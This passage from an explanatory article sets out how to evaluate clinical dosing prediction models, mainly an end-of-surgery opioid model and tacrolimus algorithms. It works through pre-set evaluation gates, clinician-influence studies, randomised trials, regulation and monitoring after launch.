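Readers who want to know whether a study's results are trustworthy need a different tool, PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025. Its users answer questions about the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, with separate parts for developing a model and for evaluating it. A study that excludes every patient who was too drowsy to give a pain score, and says so clearly, satisfies the TRIPOD+AI item on eligibility. An assessor using PROBAST+AI should still mark it down, because the excluded patients may be the ones who received too much morphine.

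Investigators can apply the same questions to their own protocol while they can still change it. For OPIAID, an assessor might ask why eligibility depends on the anaesthetist's decision to give an opioid, whether every input was in the record when the model ran, and whether choosing the better finalist on the same 656 patients overstates its performance. The most serious question would be about the reference dose, because its calculation favours the clinicians.

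PROBAST+AI is a tool for prediction models, so a low risk-of-bias rating would not show whether the recommended doses are right. Xu and colleagues planned to examine whether the original PROBAST was suitable for counterfactual models.

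## Deciding whether the model may influence treatment

After silent running, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for anaesthetists to start seeing the model's recommendations. That decision is easier to defend if the criteria were written down beforehand. The sample protocol for a morphine model included three such thresholds. A fuller set of criteria, sometimes called a gate, also covers vulnerable patient groups and a comparison with a simple dosing rule.

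### A worked gate for an opioid model

The thresholds and results below are invented. They assume 656 patients and errors with a standard deviation of 5 mg.

| Criterion | Threshold | Who sets it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 95% confidence interval for the average error within ±1 mg | Anaesthetists and recovery nurses | +0.3 mg (−0.1 to 0.7): pass |
| Doses above a safe ceiling | Upper 95% limit below 1% of patients | Anaesthetists and a pharmacist from outside the project | 2 patients (upper limit 0.96%): pass |
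| Calibration in frail patients | 95% confidence interval for their average error within ±2 mg | Anaesthetists and geriatricians | +3.0 mg (1.8 to 4.2): fail |
| Missing inputs | No recommendation for at most 5% of patients | Anaesthetists and the hospital's IT department | 3%: pass |
| Gain over a weight-based rule | At least 10 percentage points more doses within 2 mg of the reference dose, at the lower 95% limit | Anaesthetists and hospital managers | 15 points (11 to 19): pass |

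The model passes on average because only 66 of the 656 patients are frail. Their recommended doses are 3 mg too high on average, and the doses for the other 590 have no bias, so the overall bias is 66 × 3 / 656 = 0.3 mg. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would give too much morphine to the patients whose breathing morphine is most likely to slow. The hospital could still use the model for everyone else, but only if the software can identify frail patients from their records.

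The gate would have similar rows for patients with chronic pain and for each hospital. Some groups will be too small to pass. For the 20 frail patients with chronic pain in the earlier example, the model would fail a ±2 mg threshold even if it had no bias, because the margin of error is ±2.2 mg. A margin of ±1 mg requires about 96 patients. The investigators should either recruit that many from each group they name or agree beforehand not to use the model for any group that falls short. They should also keep the list of groups short. If a good model has an independent 10% chance of failing by bad luck in each of six groups, it has a 47% chance of failing in at least one.

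The ceiling is useful because it doesn't depend on the reference dose. A panel might set it at 8 mg for a frail 85-year-old and 25 mg for a healthy young adult. The software can also cap the displayed dose at the ceiling, but the investigators should count how many of the model's original outputs exceed it, because a 40 mg recommendation that the software cuts to 8 mg still indicates a fault in the model.

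Developers shouldn't set these thresholds alone, since they have often spent years on the model and want hospitals to use it. The thresholds should also be set before anyone sees the results, since a committee that already knew about the 3 mg error could find a plausible reason to widen the tolerance for frail patients to 5 mg. A failed criterion should therefore block the next stage, but meeting every criterion shouldn't oblige anyone to proceed.

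### A trial that met its threshold and stopped anyway

A Dutch trial in children receiving kidney transplants shows why clinicians need that freedom to stop. In *A Population Pharmacokinetic Model Does Not Predict the Optimal Starting Dose*, Andrews, de Winter and colleagues (2019) tested a formula that set the first dose of tacrolimus based on the child's weight, the child's CYP3A5 genotype and whether the kidney came from a living donor. They had already validated the underlying pharmacokinetic model internally and on 23 other children.

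With ordinary weight-based dosing, about 30% of children had a blood level in the target range on the third day. The researchers hoped to raise this to at least 55%. They planned to check the results after 16 children and to stop if four or fewer were on target. Five were, so the trial could continue.

The researchers stopped it because the formula had overdosed three children. All three carried a CYP3A5 variant that speeds up the breakdown of tacrolimus, and all had kidneys from deceased donors. For two of them, the formula recommended about 0.80 mg/kg a day, roughly twice the dose for children with deceased donors but without the variant. Doctors measured all three children's tacrolimus levels early and cut their doses.

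The individual results make the pass look even weaker. One of the five children counted as on target was among those three. After a single dose, that child's level had reached 11 ng/mL, inside the target range of 10 to 15, and the doctors then reduced the dose. Without this child, only four would have been on target, and the trial would have ended under its rule.

The threshold was also easy to pass. A formula no better than usual dosing, with a 30% chance of success per child, would still have had a 55% chance of at least five successes in 16 children. Interim checks like this are meant to stop clear failures early, and a hospital should not treat passing one as evidence that a model works.

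### Simulated cases with clinicians

The earlier stages test the model's doses, but patients will receive the doses that clinicians choose after seeing the model's advice. Clinicians may accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it, and tests on old records or in silent running don't measure how they will respond.

The cheapest way to find out is with written cases like those in the Danish survey of anaesthesia staff. Each participant chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and then chooses a final dose. The influence of the advice is

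w = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An anaesthetist who first chooses 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 16 mg and settles on 13 mg has a w of 0.5. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means accepting it completely.

The investigators should include some deliberately bad recommendations. Suppose an anaesthetist would give a frail patient 5 mg, the software recommends 15 mg, and the anaesthetist gives 9 mg. Here w is 0.4, and the patient would receive 4 mg more than without the software. If w is about the same for good and bad advice, clinicians are not filtering out the model's mistakes, and the gate needs a stricter limit on dangerous recommendations. The investigators can also test whether displaying a range of doses, or the predicted pain and nausea at each dose, helps clinicians notice errors.

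Such a study cannot harm patients. But an anaesthetist answering a questionnaire has no surgeon waiting or alarm sounding, and so may consider the advice more carefully than in theatre.

### A small supervised live study

In the next step, clinicians see the model's recommendations for real patients under close supervision. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey et al., 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such studies. The group consulted more than 120 experts before agreeing on its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. According to the paper, these studies are meant to check, on a small scale and before a larger trial, how the system performs in real care, whether it is safe and how people use it. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, includes describing the intended users and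 where the system fits into care.

For a morphine model, a study might begin with 50 healthy adults having routine operations. The anaesthetist enters a provisional dose, sees the model's recommendation and chooses the final dose, while a second anaesthetist watches and can intervene. The software records all three doses, the time taken and the reason for any disagreement. The investigators might find that the recommendation arrives after the anaesthetist has already drawn up the morphine, or that staff mistake the morphine dose for a dose of another opioid.

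Fifty patients are too few to establish safety. If none of them has dangerously slow breathing, the true risk could still be as high as 5.8%. Without a control group, the study also can't show that the model improved anyone's care.

Results are easier to misread when researchers compare patients in a live study with earlier patients. *From Patient Selection to Surveillance*, a review of AI in radioiodine therapy, describes a model by Liu and colleagues (2024) that predicts levothyroxine doses after thyroid cancer treatment. About a month after treatment, 52.1% of patients in the study had reached their hormone target, compared with 10.5% of earlier patients. Some of this large difference could have occurred without the model, because clinics may test patients and adjust their doses more promptly during a study. The model's dose was within 12.5 micrograms of the correct one in only 53.4% of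 cases.

The group behind the children's tacrolimus trial had a better result in adults. *Insights into the Pharmacogenetics of Tacrolimus Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics* reports that 58% of kidney recipients given a starting dose from the group's adult algorithm were on target by the third day, compared with 37% of earlier patients. The researchers studied the same drug with the same type of comparison both times, but they could not have predicted from the validation on paper that dosing by algorithm would fail in children and apparently succeed in adults.

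### A randomised comparison with usual care

A randomised trial can show whether access to the model changes patients' results, because chance decides who is treated with its help. As *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) explains, the trial protocol should describe the planned system, the workflow and the handling of inputs and outputs under the SPIRIT-AI guideline. Under CONSORT-AI, the trial report should describe how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and what happened when it made errors. The review recommends that, before researchers finish establishing a model's accuracy, they start recording how clinicians act on or override its advice.

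The trial must be much larger if clinicians often ignore the model's advice. Suppose following the advice would reduce the share of patients with moderate pain from 40% to 33%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting this reduction needs about 740 patients per group. If clinicians ignore half of the advice and the reduction shrinks to 3.5 percentage points, the trial needs about 3,000 per group. Investigators can estimate how often clinicians will follow the advice from the simulated cases and the small live study. *Computer-assisted dosing recommendation framework*, a Leuven thesis on tacrolimus dosing, reports that simulating a trial beforehand persuaded the clinical team to raise enrolment from 100 to 200 patients.

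The investigators also have to choose whether to randomise individual patients or whole hospitals. If they randomise patients, an anaesthetist who sees the model recommend 15 mg for several patients with chronic pain may start giving 15 mg to similar patients in the control group. Randomising hospitals avoids this but requires more patients. Karlsen and colleagues plan to test the best OPIAID model as decision support against standard care, but their published plan covers only the validation before that trial.

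#### What recent dosing trials found

*Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* found only four clinical trials among its 115 studies. In one, Shi and colleagues randomised 40 liver recipients to a starting dose set by a genetic model or by doctors' experience. The model group reached the recommended blood level more often, 75% against 40% (p = 0.025), and needed fewer dose changes, 2.75 against 6.05 on average. The doctors gave nearly everyone a similar dose for their weight, between 0.045 and 0.057 mg/kg a day, while the model's doses ranged from 0.023 to 0.096 mg/kg.

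According to the review, the sample of hospital inpatients was too small to generalise from. If each group had 20 patients, which fits the published p-value, the result was 15 patients against 8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.054. The trial is encouraging, but different outcomes in a few patients could have changed its conclusion.

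A larger trial followed in Belgium. UZ Leuven's *AI predicts the right medication dosage after a kidney transplant* (2025) reports that the hospital randomised 293 kidney recipients, two-thirds of them to a model that calculates each day's tacrolimus dose from the electronic record. It is a pharmacokinetic model that adapts to each patient, though the hospital calls it AI. Patients in the model group reached the target level sooner and had steadier levels. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Model-based Medication Dosing Assist for Tacrolimus in Kidney Transplantation*, shows that the trial was too small to compare organ rejection or survival.

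Doctors followed more than 99% of the model's recommendations. This may mean that the advice was good, that doctors had stopped checking it, or both. According to the registry entry, patients face no risk from taking part because a doctor approves every dose. But when doctors accept nearly every recommendation, their approval is a weak safeguard unless they are much more likely to reject bad advice than good. A trial of a mostly accurate model can't show whether they are. Showing doctors a few deliberately wrong recommendations in simulated cases would have tested this safely.

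A third trial raises the question of how complex a model needs to be. Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, randomised 62 patients to usual dosing or to a simple formula:

next dose = current dose × (target level / current level)

If a patient's level is 6 ng/mL on 4 mg a day and the target is 9, the formula sets the next day's dose at 6 mg. Among the 56 patients analysed, levels were more than 2 ng/mL outside the target range on 24.2% of days with the formula and 38.4% with usual care (p = 0.029). The share of days with any deviation was similar, at 71.7% and 77.3%, and six patients in each group had a rejection episode. Clinicians overrode none of the 223 recommendations.

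Any machine-learning model for daily tacrolimus dosing should therefore have to beat this formula. The Leuven trial compared its model only with doctors, so it doesn't show that the hospital needed anything more elaborate than the formula. But the formula doesn't guarantee good control. Andrews and colleagues encouraged doctors to use it after the third day of their trial, and only 20% of the children were on target on day seven and 36% on day ten.

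Other trials have been less successful or are still under way. *Personalised approach to venous thromboembolism prophylaxis in heavier critically ill patients* (2026) tested a weight-based algorithm for preventing blood clots, built into the hospital's record system. It missed its preset feasibility threshold, so even a simple rule can fail once it has to fit into ordinary care. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a machine-learning algorithm for fluid treatment in sepsis, which was built into the record systems of six American hospitals. The software finds eligible patients, classifies them, randomises them and alerts the clinician to an alternative fluid, which makes a large trial much cheaper to run.

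Most of these trials measured drug levels, a proxy for what patients care about. Research on levothyroxine has begun to examine those outcomes more directly. A Norwegian group developed a dosing aid on 46 patients whose thyroid had been removed, then randomised 145 others to dose adjustment with or without it after two weeks. Veeva's *Patient centered dosage of levothyroxine* lists a planned follow-up trial of 240 patients in four groups, which will examine whether reaching the right dose quickly is related to how patients feel and whether they can work. Neither patients nor doctors will be blinded, which could influence the patients' own ratings.

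### Whether strong silent results can replace a trial

Some dosing models perform so well before a trial that running one can look like a waste of time. The best evidence for this view comes from the Leuven team. Dirk Kuypers, who led the trial, told UZ Leuven that the earlier computer simulations were almost identical to the model's decisions for new patients. If simulations predict a trial that closely, a hospital leaves its patients on inferior doses for the several years it waits for the trial. Doctors also use many dosing rules that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, and they can reject a model's advice as easily as they can reject a rule.

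Estimates from old records can look even more impressive. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* describes an algorithm that achieved a good response in 80.8% of patients, compared with 41.6% for clinicians. It also reports a study of 28,232 patients in which each 10% increase in doses consistent with an algorithm was associated with a 6.78% improvement in the time patients' blood clotting stayed in the target range.

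Andrews and colleagues, whose model had passed internal and external validation, concluded that validation on paper does not guarantee that a model works in practice, which is one reason to run a trial. The association between good results and warfarin doses that match the algorithm could also arise even if the algorithm helps nobody. When a patient's clotting is stable, both the doctor and the algorithm leave the dose alone, so stable patients could have both matching doses and good results. Silent testing also cannot show whether clinicians will notice the model's errors.

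Kuypers argues that simulations save money by showing which models are not worth testing on patients, but his team still ran a trial, so their experience doesn't support skipping one. For tacrolimus, though, a hospital might reasonably introduce a small update to a proven model without a new trial, because a blood test the next day will reveal a wrong dose before it has done much harm.

An end-of-surgery opioid model has no such protection, because no blood level defines the right dose, the patient receives the dose only once, and an overdose can stop the patient's breathing within the hour. OPIAID's results from silent testing will also depend on a reference dose that starts from the dose the clinician chose. Even excellent results would justify only a supervised live study followed by a randomised trial.

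### How US and EU rules treat dosing software

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. An anaesthetist at the end of an operation would struggle to do this for a complex model. Developers of a model that recommends opioid doses should therefore expect the Food and Drug Administration to treat it as a device.

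The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Since too much morphine can kill, a model that recommends opioid doses could belong in class III. The regulation has a separate route, with its own conditions, for devices that a hospital makes and uses only in-house. UZ Leuven is considering both routes for its tacrolimus model.

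Neither system requires a randomised trial for every dosing tool, so a hospital can't assume that a legally marketed product has been through one.

### Monitoring after launch

A hospital that adopts the model still has to watch for failures that appear later. Staff can easily detect some of them by tracking how often inputs are missing, how often the model exceeds its ceiling and how often clinicians override it, and comparing each month with the silent period. The hospital should name a person who can switch the model off and write down when they should do so.

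Rare harms take longer to detect. Suppose 0.5% of patients need naloxone. A group of hospitals with 20,000 patients a year would expect about eight cases a month, so a doubling would stand out within a month or two. A single hospital with 1,000 patients a year would expect five cases annually and would have ten or more by chance in about one year out of 30. Hospitals that use the same model therefore need to pool their reports.

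It is much harder to tell whether the model still gives the best dose. Before launch, anaesthetists disagreed, so similar patients received different doses. If anaesthetists now accept 99% of the recommendations, similar patients receive nearly the same dose, and the new records no longer show how those patients would have fared on a different one. Of 20,000 patients, only 200 would receive a dose the model did not recommend, and those would be patients an anaesthetist considered unusual. A model retrained on these records would mostly learn the results of its own advice.

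OPIAID's reference dose would make the problem harder to see. In the earlier example, the model's 15 mg counted as wrong by 3 mg for a patient who woke in moderate pain after 10 mg. If, after launch, the anaesthetist gives a similar patient the recommended 15 mg and the patient does well, the rules leave the reference dose at 15 mg and the model's error is zero. The calculation favoured clinicians during silent running, but after launch it would favour the model, whose measured accuracy would improve immediately without any change to the software.

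The hospital can recover some of the missing evidence by asking anaesthetists to enter a provisional dose before they see the advice. This shows how much the model changes practice, but not how patients would have fared on the provisional dose. To learn that, the hospital could withhold the advice for a random 5% of patients. With 20,000 patients a year, 1,000 would receive usual care, which is enough to estimate the advice's effect on the rate of moderate pain to within about three percentage points.

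If a trial has already shown that the model helps, withholding its advice may be hard to justify. The hospital could instead randomise patients between two doses that the model rates almost equally, such as 9 and 11 mg. Each patient would still receive a dose that the model rates highly, and the doses would vary enough for the hospital to check whether pain and adverse events still change with the dose as the model predicts.
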